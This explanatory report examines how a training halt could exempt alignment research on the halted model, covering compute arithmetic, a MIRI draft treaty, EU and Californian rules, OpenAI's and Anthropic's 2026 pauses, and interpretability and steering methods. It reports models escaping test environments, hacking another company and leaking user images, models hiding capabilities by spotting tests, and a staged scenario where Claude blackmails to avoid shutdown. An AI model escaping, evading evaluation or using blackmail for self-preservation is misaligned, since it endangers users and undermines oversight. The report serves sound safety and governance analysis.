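# Fine-tuning and compute limits for research on an AI model that triggered a training halt

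## What does a training halt stop, and why exempt research on the halted model?

A training halt is a rule or decision that stops further training of AI models once a stated condition, the trigger, is met. The trigger may be a measured capability, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, or an event, such as a model getting out of its test environment. The model that set off the halt is called the halted model, and its development must stop. A halt can still include a research exemption, which allows named kinds of work on the halted model to continue. The work usually proposed for exemption is alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend and how to tell when they do not. The effect of an exemption depends on whether researchers may change the model or only examine it, and on whether a limit on computing power can keep the permitted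 work from becoming the development that the halt forbids.

As of December 2026, no binding training halt with an exemption for research on the halted model appears to exist. The companies that signed the White House's AI accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December and to have minimum internal controls by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These measures apply to companies that keep training. The France-led safety declaration of November 2026 covers shared risk assessments and early warning of incidents, and Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* describes it as non-binding. Companies paused some of their own training in 2026, but they can lift those pauses themselves. Several groups have also drafted international agreements, but the drafts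 are not binding.

### Weights, training and inference

A current AI model consists mostly of its weights, a very large set of numbers. The weights set the strength of the connections between the units of a neural network and determine how the model responds to an input. Training is the automated process that adjusts the weights. Any adjustment to them, by whatever method, is a weight update.

Pre-training comes first. The model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound and acquires broad knowledge from them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training is all later training of the same model, and it takes several forms:

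- Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of examples. In safety fine-tuning the examples show safer behaviour, for instance refusals to help with a weapon.
- In reinforcement learning (RL) the model produces attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the weights shift towards what scored well. The grader may reflect human preferences, or it may be an automatic check such as whether a program runs.
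- Unlearning is training meant to remove a body of knowledge or a skill.

Inference means running the model to produce output, which leaves its weights unchanged. A model's ability can still vary while its weights stay fixed. Reasoning systems, for example, write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they solve harder problems when given more computation at the time of use. Evaluators therefore try to bring out the most a model can do, a process called elicitation, by using better prompts, added software tools or some extra fine-tuning.

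### Capability triggers and compute limits

The simplest kind of halt forbids any training run above a fixed amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would block every training run beyond a critical threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

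Compute is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts and outsiders, such as the firms renting out the chips, can check it, as Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They also call it an imperfect proxy for risk. Abilities do not always rise smoothly with compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites the development of OpenAI's GPT-3, during which performance on arithmetic stayed near zero and then jumped at about 2×10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the choice of measure, but the jump is still important if the goal is a correct answer. Heim and Koessler would use compute as a first filter and capability tests to decide what follows.

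A capability trigger halts training when tests show that a model can do something dangerous. This is closer to what people worry about than the amount of compute used, but it comes later because there has to be a model to test. The dangerous model therefore already exists when the halt begins. Scher and colleagues set their compute limit low to avoid this. They argue that once developers have trained a system that could do catastrophic harm merely by running, governments must control inference as well as training, which takes more intrusive measures. Unlike a compute limit that works as intended, a capability trigger always leaves a halted model, and someone has to decide what researchers may do with it.

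The tests may also understate the model's dangerous capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, which could let such capabilities go undetected in an evaluation. The test results that trigger a halt are therefore something like a lower bound on what the model can do, and finding the true level is a reason to keep studying it.

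In a 2026 report on the automation of AI research, IFP, a US think tank, proposes something that resembles a halt trigger with an exemption for safety work. It suggests setting thresholds for the riskiest automated research. If a company crosses one, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips towards spreading existing AI more widely or towards research that makes further automation safer. This is much milder than a halt, because it relies on incentives and IFP's version of "pacing" could still permit faster progress than today's. But like a research exemption, it assumes that one can move resources from capability work to safety work and verify that they are used there.

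### The dilemma

The case for allowing research on the halted model is that it is the best example of the danger. If it triggered the halt by deceiving its evaluators, or by planning an attack that older models could not plan, then the older models may lack what researchers need to study. Scher and colleagues expect far harder alignment problems to appear only at advanced levels of capability, where mistakes might be impossible to repair. They offer this as a reason never to build such models, but once one exists, the same claim is a reason to study it, because work on weaker systems would miss the hardest problems. This research also matters for how a halt ends, because their possible conditions for lifting restrictions include an alignment field with years of success, and that record would be worth less if it came only from easier cases.

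The trouble is that alignment researchers use the same methods that developers use to make models more capable. Both fine-tune models, train them with RL, elicit hidden abilities and give them longer to reason. Developers have lately relied on these methods more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have increasingly come from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-5 with less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, and *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) credits GPT-5's better performance to post-training.

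Older figures support the same conclusion. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, while fine-tuning usually used around 1% of the pre-training compute and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of. Those figures predate the recent growth of RL, so they don't show how much compute a developer would use now. Even so, they suggest that a halt that stopped pre-training but let all post-training continue as "research" would leave developers a way to make a stronger model with relatively little compute. A halt that banned every weight update would prevent this, but it would also prevent research into whether training can make this particular model safer.

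The rule could depend on the purpose of the work. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) sorts post-training partly by objective, separating safety-targeted training, which shapes refusals and the avoidance of harm, from training that extends a model to new subjects or improves its multi-step reasoning. These distinctions are sensible, but they depend on what the researchers intend, and an inspector can examine only the training run. Training a model to spot security holes in its own code is safety work by objective, but it also gives the model practice at finding security holes. The overlap may not be total, since teaching a model to decline a request does not obviously make it better at fulfilling one. How much each method raises capability has to be tested, and probably differs a lot between methods.

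### What an exemption can regulate

An exemption can set conditions on what researchers do to the weights, how much compute they use, and where the results may go. People debating "allowing safety research" tend to treat these conditions as one, although a rule can be strict on one and loose on another.

The strictest rule on weights lets researchers only run and inspect the reference copy, meaning the halted model's weights as they stood at the halt. A looser rule also lets them create branches, which are copies whose weights research has changed. This rule might require a capability re-test, which repeats the trigger's tests on each branch to see whether it has become more capable than the reference copy.

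*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes low-rank adaptation, a common technique in which training leaves the base model frozen and puts the newly trained numbers in a small "adapter" attached to it. The combined model can behave differently from the base model even though none of the original weights change. A rule that protected only the original file would allow unlimited training of this kind, so the wording has to count an adapter as a weight update and a base model with an adapter as a branch. Scher and colleagues' draft defines a training run as any process that optimises an AI's parameters, which is broad enough to include training an adapter.

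A compute cap sets the maximum number of FLOP that the exempted research may use. It needs a figure for inference as well as for training, but *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews existing compute thresholds and finds that none covers inference. The paper also lists four ways, collected by Pistillo and Villalobos, to reach frontier capability while staying under a training threshold: fine-tune a smaller pre-trained model, reuse components of existing models, expand a model, or use an unusually large amount of compute on inference. Research on a halted model starts from a better position than any of these because the model is already at the frontier.

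A developer might use the results of this research by releasing a branch as a product, carrying a training method over to its next model, or training another system on the halted model's outputs. This last practice, distillation, can take very little data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by state-of-the-art ones. Distillation needs a stronger teacher, so it cannot directly advance the frontier, but a halted model would be an excellent teacher for weaker models.

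A compute cap would not catch such transfers unless its drafters chose carefully what to count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), written for the EU's AI Act, exclude the compute that went into the parent model in distillation. They also exclude purely diagnostic work, such as model evaluations, and experiments whose only benefit is what humans learn from them. These exclusions are reasonable for classifying a finished model, but a research exemption that copied them would leave a lot of useful development work uncounted.

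### Two formulas and an illustrative model

Two standard estimates turn these questions into numbers. They count tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes:

- Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- Inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters, for each token

"Parameters" here means roughly the number of weights. Both estimates appear in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and *CWM* (2025), a paper on a language model for writing code, sets out the derivation. As a token passes through the network, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Inference needs only this forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how the weights should change. This takes about twice as much compute, or 4 FLOP per weight, because the calculation has to cover the inputs to each layer as well as the weights. Training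 therefore takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token.

Some models use only part of their weights on each token, so the formulas should count only active parameters, as *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, does. The formulas also leave out attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to the others in its input. The GPT-3 paper puts attention at typically under 10% of total compute for the models it covers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* treats the omission as safe when the model's width (the length of the list of numbers it carries for each token) exceeds a twelfth of the input length. For an input of a million tokens, the width would have to exceed 83,000, so the factor of 2 is an underestimate for a narrower model reading transcripts that long.

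This section and later ones illustrate the arithmetic with a hypothetical halted model that has 5×10^11 active parameters and was trained on 10^14 tokens.

| Illustrative halted model | Value |
|---|---|
| Active parameters | 5×10^11 |
| Training tokens | 10^14 |
| Original training compute | 3×10^26 FLOP |
| Further training, per token | 3×10^12 FLOP |
| Inference, per token | 10^12 FLOP |

The European Commission rates an Nvidia H100 chip at 989 trillion FLOP per second and assumes that training uses half of that. On those figures, the original training would take 100,000 of these chips about 70 days. Its total compute is 30 times the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

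Research runs can be far smaller. Fine-tuning this model on 10^8 tokens, several hundred novels' worth of text, would take 3×10^20 FLOP, a millionth of the original training compute. A hundred H100s could do it in under two hours at the same efficiency. RL uses both formulas, since the model must generate its attempts and then train on them. That takes about 4×10^12 FLOP per token if it trains once on everything it writes, not counting the grader. A training cap of 1% of the original compute would allow 3×10^24 FLOP for this model, enough for ten thousand 10^8-token fine-tuning runs.

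## What do existing drafts, laws and company pauses allow?

The 1% cap in that calculation is an illustration. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose an actual limit on further training of existing models, which would be one-thirtieth of that cap for the illustrative model. Laws in Europe and California count later training but do not limit it. The companies that paused work in 2026 gave no figures.

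### The limits in the MIRI draft

The draft would require states that join to ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. These states would also have to report every run above 10^22 FLOP in advance and get it approved.

The draft defines post-training more broadly than usual. The term covers all training after a model's pre-training, and also "any training performed on an AI created before this Agreement entered into force". Every model that exists when the agreement takes effect therefore gets the lower limit, and a company couldn't claim the higher one by resuming an old model's unfinished pre-training. Scher and colleagues explain that between 50 and 100 models were above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and that developers had released the weights of many of them. Governments can't stop people from running those models, but they can try to prevent "large modifications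 to them via post-training".

For the illustrative model, the ban begins at about 0.03% of the original compute, or 33 billion tokens of fine-tuning. This still allows a lot of safety research. A lab could do 33 fine-tuning runs of 10^8 tokens each before their combined compute reached the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP, where reporting starts.

Scher and colleagues would let developers train with less than 10^22 FLOP "without oversight or approval". They chose that limit because models trained from scratch with so little compute have appeared innocuous so far. The same reasoning does not carry over to a halted model. The illustrative model, for example, might already be able to break into computer networks. With 10^22 FLOP, a developer could, without approval, put it through RL on about 2.5 billion tokens of its own attempts.

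The limits also apply to each training run separately. Neither the definitions nor the article on training has a rule for adding up successive runs on one model. Ten runs of 9×10^21 FLOP, each starting from the previous run's weights, might therefore count as ten small runs instead of one run of 9×10^22 FLOP. Inspectors may well reject that reading, but a research exemption should state explicitly whether successive runs are added together.

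Scher and colleagues are more careful in the draft about how to count the operations in a single run. They use either the equivalent number in a standard 16-bit format or the total in the format used, whichever is higher. A developer therefore can't lower the count by using less precise numbers, which let modern chips do more operations per second.

### Approval, and what counts as safety work

A post-training run between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP needs approval. Before the run starts, the government responsible must report it to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's technical agency, and include all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors must be present at the facility and approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. The run may use only techniques on an approved list.

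The list is meant to keep new training methods from making AI more capable, but it also restricts alignment research, because a better way to train a model to be honest is itself a new training method. Until the agency adds that method to the list, researchers can test it only in runs below 10^22 FLOP. This may be enough for many experiments, but not for finding out whether the method still works at the scale of a real post-training run.

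A separate article restricts research by subject, whatever its size. It covers improvements to the training of general-purpose AI "that would significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" or greatly cut the compute needed. Alignment research is not itself a restricted subject, but an alignment technique that also made training much more efficient would be covered. The agency would class such work as either controlled, meaning it could continue under monitoring, or prohibited. Researchers could not publish or teach prohibited work, even if it had a safety benefit.

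The agency may also grant exceptions, which the draft calls carve-outs, for activities such as "safety evaluations", self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Its director can add other activities that he or she considers safe. The United States and China can each veto an exception. An exception can allow a run above the 10^24 FLOP limit.

This is the closest the training article comes to a research exemption, but it does not settle whether safety fine-tuning is allowed. Some evaluations include a little fine-tuning for elicitation, but their purpose is to measure a model, and it is much less clear that "safety evaluations" would cover an attempt to make the model safer by changing it. The director could allow such an attempt under the broader wording, but the exemption would then depend on one official's judgment and two governments' consent. A smaller problem is that the text allows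 exceptions to the "Strict Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP but does not mention the separate post-training threshold, which is the one that would apply to a model that already exists.

The draft also contains something like a capability trigger. If monitoring finds "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agency can order a pause to a training run, or to a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe to continue. An order against all further training of a named model would be a training halt in the sense used here. It would not cover inference, so researchers could keep running and examining the model.

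Finally, the compute thresholds can change. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If post-training improved at the same rate, which is uncertain, a developer could do as much with 10^23 FLOP in two years as with 9×10^23 FLOP today. The agency's director can therefore change the thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the agreement's governing council, at first only the United States and China, approves it. The director could use this power to tighten a research cap after a surprising result, so researchers would have to plan for the possibility of their compute budget shrinking halfway through a project.

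AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* recommends, rather than forecasts, a similarly ambitious delay. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays it until 2040. The rules for research on existing models would matter far more over ten years than in a pause of a few weeks. Researchers would have time to try every permitted method many times, so even a modest yearly compute allowance could add up to a large change in a model.

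### Laws that count later training

Existing law offers two other ways to count. Both decide who owes which duties. Neither sets a maximum on training.

Under the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models, a company that modifies a model somebody else built becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The company then takes on a provider's duties, such as documentation. The threshold is meant to spare the thousands of firms that lightly adapt a model for their own use from these duties.

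California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. That total includes compute from the original training run and from later fine-tuning, RL and other material modifications. Developers above the threshold must meet disclosure requirements, which include reporting serious safety incidents to the state.

| Rule, applied to the illustrative model | FLOP | Share of original compute | Equivalent fine-tuning tokens |
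|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft: approval needed above | 10^22 | 0.003% | 3.3 billion |
| MIRI draft: post-training banned above | 10^23 | 0.03% | 33 billion |
| Illustrative 1% cap | 3×10^24 | 1% | 1 trillion |
| EU guidelines: modifier becomes provider above | 10^26 | 33% | 33 trillion |

The European figure is a thousand times the MIRI limit. It would be useless as a cap on research, because a developer could complete an entire commercial post-training programme and stay below it. Even the largest fine-tuning share that Heim and Koessler knew of, about 14%, is less than half the guidelines' threshold. The guidelines, however, were never meant to limit research.

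California's threshold would not work as a cap either, because the illustrative model is already three times over it and more training only adds to a total that has no upper limit. But its way of counting is worth borrowing. A cap that added up all later training of a model would close the gap in the MIRI draft, since ten small runs in a row would count as one large one. The drafters would still have to decide how to count branches. If two teams each make a branch from the reference copy, neither branch contains the other's training, but both teams draw on the same research budget and learn from the results. An exemption might need both a limit on each branch, to restrict how far any one copy can move from the original, and a limit on all branches together, to restrict how much the developer can learn by trial and error.

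### OpenAI's safety framework and the August pause

OpenAI once had a written rule that separated research by purpose. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, graded models by risk, with Critical as the highest grade. OpenAI committed not to develop a Critical model further until safeguards had lowered the risk, but said this should not rule out safety-enhancing development. It would keep enhancing the model's capabilities only if it could reasonably assure itself that this was safe. The framework set no compute limit on the safety work and included no test for distinguishing safety development from capabilities development.

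Its 2025 replacement relies more on safeguards. A model that reaches Critical must have them during development as well as before release.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then stopped some of its training for two weeks, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have Critical cyberattack skills.

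According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI paused RL on its latest models intended for deployment. It also paused inference in its research clusters where the model could execute code or use tools capable of reaching the internet, and assessed these jobs one by one before letting them resume. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended. In the meantime, the company would "conduct smaller-scale training and evaluations" to assess the model's behaviour, test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment.

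That sentence is the closest company practice comes to a research exemption with a cap. It allows weight updates, gives a purpose and restricts size. But OpenAI did not say how small "smaller-scale" was. If the planned run needed 10^26 FLOP, a run of 10^24 FLOP would be much smaller but still ten times the MIRI limit for post-training. OpenAI also did not promise to stop if the smaller runs made the model more capable. Evidence from the smaller runs was meant to help OpenAI decide whether to go ahead with the large one, so they were both research and preparation.

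Many Astra jobs could not restart until engineers had moved them to better protected systems, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. Under this arrangement, all work stops while it is unsafe to run, and alignment research restarts before the rest. After a security failure, this may be more sensible than letting alignment research continue throughout, because a model can escape from a badly secured alignment experiment just as it can from a badly secured commercial one.

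Alignment work would also be hard to count separately, because OpenAI was applying alignment techniques at more stages of its RL runs, including training for honesty and changes to the reward models that serve as graders. Stopping the large run also stopped the alignment training that OpenAI would have done in it. Monitoring creates a smaller accounting problem. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system added 20% to the inference compute of the work it watched. An exemption with an inference cap would have to specify whether monitoring counts toward the cap, since counting it would give researchers a reason to monitor less.

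A company that pauses some of its work may still keep its chips in use. OpenAI published a chart of its compute use over this period, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* described the compute as having "moved rather than stopped". A cap on research into one model does little to slow a company that can move the rest of its chips to its next model.

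OpenAI soon ended the hold and restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). In the same document, it named Astra its first model at the Critical level for cyber risk. Astra began to reach customers in early September, with restrictions on its cyber skills. Critical, the highest grade in the framework, therefore led to a delay and more safeguards, and the company alone decided when the evidence was good enough.

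### The September pause

Later that month, OpenAI imposed a much broader pause. During a training task that involved searching the web, an agent had found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* lists this incident among several security failures before the pause, along with unauthorised access to government websites.

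OpenAI stopped the training run concerned. It then announced, in a statement that the Press Trust of India quoted, a pause of "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. "With tool-use" may describe all three activities or only inference. If it describes all three, OpenAI could still have fine-tuned a model on a fixed set of written examples, since this requires no tools. If it describes only inference, the pause covered all training of those models. OpenAI's later summary supports the second reading but does not settle the matter. In an essay of 30 November, which The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* describes, OpenAI wrote that it had stopped both training and evaluating its top models that month to make time for safety and security work, and that it had lost ground to competitors as a result.

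Evaluations stopped in September, although they had continued in August because OpenAI wanted evidence about the model. Most proposals for a research exemption would list evaluations first among permitted work, but the danger in September came from running the model with access to tools, which many evaluations require. The safety work OpenAI had in mind was probably mostly on the systems around the model.

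The two pauses suggest that an exemption should permit different activities depending on what triggered the halt. If the model scored high on a test of dangerous capability, running it unchanged in a sealed laboratory adds little new danger, so updating its weights needs the stricter rule. If the model has escaped its test environment, running it with tools is the immediate danger, while fine-tuning it on fixed text is comparatively safe until somebody runs the result.

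OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. It does not seem to have announced an end to the pause. At the start of December, Webtekno said it was still unclear whether the pause was in force.

### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

Anthropic initially took a different position, saying in August that its most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of November it had adopted two measures that slowed its own work, though neither is a halt on a particular model.

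Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use the model for research "aimed at furthering the development of upcoming models", according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. Earlier that month, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days in the essay that describes the 14-day wait. The company's wait is therefore less than a quarter of his recommended minimum, though he said the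 company might lengthen it over time.

The rule depends on the purpose of the work. Anthropic may use the new model immediately to look for security holes in its own systems or to study how the model behaves, because neither is aimed at building a successor. The rule sets no compute limit on this work. Other work is harder to classify. For example, a better method for detecting deception in the new model would also be useful in training the next one. Because the rule restricts work "aimed at" building a successor, Anthropic has to judge its own intentions.

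Unlike the usual research exemption, the waiting period also restricts the tasks that the new model performs, not changes to its weights. Anthropic could therefore fine-tune the model during those 14 days as long as the model itself was not helping with research on its successors. A training halt that copied this rule would still allow further training of the halted model. If the halt only froze the weights, the model could still help design its own replacement.

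The other measure is a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January and will extend the delay if safety and security work has not progressed enough by then. Amodei stressed that no incident or suspected incident prompted the decision. The delay did not halt any training already under way, and it did not apply to Anthropic's existing models.

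Research continued in the meantime. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was improving its RL environments and pre-training data to make models better aligned, and checking whether new algorithms were safe and easy to monitor before using them in training. It had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from the RL, pre-training and inference teams, to alignment, security and related projects, and was moving more than 100 others. It also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues.

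Moving people has an advantage over setting aside compute for safety, because skilled staff are scarce and those who work on security are not working on the next model. But some of this work, such as cleaning training data and improving RL environments, will make the next model more capable as well as safer. Anthropic could do this work because its delay applied only to the start of one pre-training run. Under a halt meant to stop a model's capabilities from growing, such work could not be exempt merely because its stated purpose was alignment.

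### Proposals for law and shared standards

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legislation that goes beyond these voluntary steps. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because, he argues, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to doubt that AI can be built safely. He still wants development to slow down, and outlines five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of frontier AI.

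The power he would give regulators bears most on research exemptions. Mathur reports that companies would have to assess the risks before they began training a new frontier model or used it internally, and that regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release if they found the risks unacceptable. If regulators blocked further training of a model after it failed a test, that would be a capability-triggered halt with legal force. What alignment researchers could do would then depend on how the law defined training. If the definition covered every weight update, as the MIRI draft's does, a blocked model could not receive even a small amount of safety fine-tuning without a specific exemption. A definition limited to pre-training would still allow all RL.

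OpenAI's essay of 30 November proposes shared standards instead of a detailed law. Companies would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The essay suggests perplexity as the most promising basis for those thresholds. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It is attractive as a threshold because it is continuous and hard to change by training a model for a particular test.

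Perplexity would be a poor test for research on a halted model. According to Webtekno, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that it is difficult to compare between laboratories and misses the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. RL tends to produce those gains, so a developer could use it to make a branch much better at attacking computer networks, and a capability re-test based on perplexity might show no improvement. OpenAI recommends using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Its essay has no mechanism for enforcing the thresholds, so each company would also decide what its own research exemption allowed.

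### Four positions

These texts and decisions can be ranked by how much research they would allow on a halted model, from none to any research with a safety purpose. The European and Californian rules are left out because they don't stop any training. The ranking is rough because only the MIRI draft was written as a set of rules for a general halt, and even that draft wasn't written for a halt on a single model.

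| Position | Closest example | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| No weight updates: researchers may only run and inspect the model | The pause orders in Scher and colleagues' draft, which stop training but not inference | Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval, and the technical agency can grant exceptions |
| Weight updates under a compute cap | Scher and colleagues' post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP; OpenAI's August 2026 hold on its largest RL run | The draft counts each run separately; OpenAI gave no figure for "smaller-scale" |
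| Exemption by purpose, without a cap | OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework; Anthropic's 14-day waiting period | OpenAI has replaced the framework; the waiting period restricts the model's tasks and not its training |
| No exemption: all work on the model stops | OpenAI's September 2026 pause | The pause was voluntary, and its wording may cover only work that involves tools |

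## Which research needs changed weights, and which does not?

A ban on weight updates would still allow a good deal of alignment research, because researchers can learn a lot about a model by running it and recording what happens inside. Other research requires training. Some methods change a model's behavior while leaving its original weights unchanged, and a carelessly worded ban would not cover them.

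### Research that only reads the model

The simplest research that leaves the weights unchanged is behavioural testing. Researchers give the model tasks, vary the wording or the available tools, and record what it does. They might check whether it lies when a lie would earn a better score, or whether it acts differently when the prompt suggests that nobody is watching.

Researchers can also record the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. Unlike the weights, activations change with each input. A probe is a small separate program that researchers train to recognise something, such as deception, from the activations. Training the probe doesn't change the model, so this is still read-only work as long as nobody feeds the probe's output back into the model. Interpretability researchers go further and try to work out what the activations represent and how the model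 uses them.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a current example, the "Jacobian lens", developed at Anthropic. The researchers measure how a small change in the activations at one layer affects what the model is likely to write, now or later in the text, and average the effect over 1,000 prompts. This gives a pattern of activation for each token in the model's vocabulary. With these patterns, researchers can turn the activations at any point into a ranked list of words the model is disposed to produce, including words it never writes.

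Calculating the lens takes a backward pass, as training does, but doesn't change the weights. A read-only rule should therefore forbid weight updates but allow backward passes, because banning backward passes would rule out some of the best tools for reading a model.

Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario where the model, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The lens produced "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, and words such as "leverage" and "blackmail" while the model processed the emails about the affair. The researchers then removed the patterns for "fake", "fictional" and related words from the activations and ran the scenario again. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and the number in which it attempted blackmail rose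 from 0 to 13 out of 180.

The model still refused to blackmail in most of the altered runs, so its good behaviour did not depend only on treating the scenario as a test. But a purely behavioural test would have shown no blackmail. A research exemption is meant to allow findings like this, which required no weight update.

The lens reads only concepts that correspond to a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that all deceptive reasoning passes through the activations it can read. A model with enough practice at a kind of misbehaviour might carry it out without leaving a trace in those activations. Finding nothing with the lens is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

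### Steering and adapters

In the blackmail experiment, the researchers both read the model's activations and altered them. Altering activations is called activation steering. Researchers usually add a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations at a chosen layer each time the model runs. The vector might be the average difference between the activations for honest and dishonest answers, so that adding it makes honest answers more likely.

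Part of a layer's calculation can be written as **Wh** + **b**. Here **h** is the incoming activations, **W** is a table of weights and **b** is a list of constants, called biases, which training also sets. Steering adds a vector **v** with strength *m*:

**Wh** + **b** + *m***v**

*Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that adding a steering vector **v**, scaled by *m*, is the same as replacing the biases **b** with **b** + *m***v**. If one developer added the vector while the model ran and another edited the biases in the stored file, the two models would behave identically. A ban on "modifying the weights" might cover only the second developer.

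This matters because trained steering vectors can do much of what ordinary training does. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors with RL on maths problems, keeping all the original weights frozen. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a single vector at the last layer closed more than half the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. The vector worked largely by making the model more likely to begin its answer with "To", and adding "To" to the end of the prompt gave about three-quarters of the same improvement. The last-layer effect was much weaker in a Llama model.

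*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that steering on only about 5–12% of tokens recovers most of the gap between some base models and their RL-trained versions. It attributes this to RL mostly teaching a model when to use skills it already has. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) found that steering vectors recover 90–96% of the gain from RL in six image generators. Those vectors imitate models already trained with RL, so RL was still needed. Image generators may also differ from language models.

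Imitating fine-tuning with steering vectors creates a loophole. *First-Order Steering* (2026) shows how to derive steering vectors from low-rank adapters. A developer could train an adapter, convert it into a vector, delete the adapter and apply the vector to the reference copy. The conversion is only approximate, but an inspector would find the original weights intact and no branch.

An adapter, which leaves the original weights frozen, can be very small. For a weight table **W** with *d* rows and *k* columns, researchers train two smaller tables, and the model uses **W** + **AB**. **A** has *d* rows and *r* columns, and **B** has *r* rows and *k* columns. If **W** is 10,000 by 10,000, it holds 100 million numbers, while an adapter with *r* = 8 holds 160,000. Researchers can keep the adapter in its own file and swap it for another, or add **AB** to **W** permanently, as *Domain Adapted Large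 Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) describes. The model's calculations are mathematically the same either way.

A limit on an adapter's size would not help much. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used RL to train just 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, for a model with 7.6 billion weights. Its average score on six maths tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training every weight. They also report a rise from 76% to 91% on a set of easier word problems, but in another of their experiments the model scored 88% on those problems before training, so the size of that gain is uncertain. They note that the model may have seen similar problems in pre-training.

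Training on written examples needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about whether adapters can match full fine-tuning in general. For RL, however, Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* finds that even small adapters do as well as full training.

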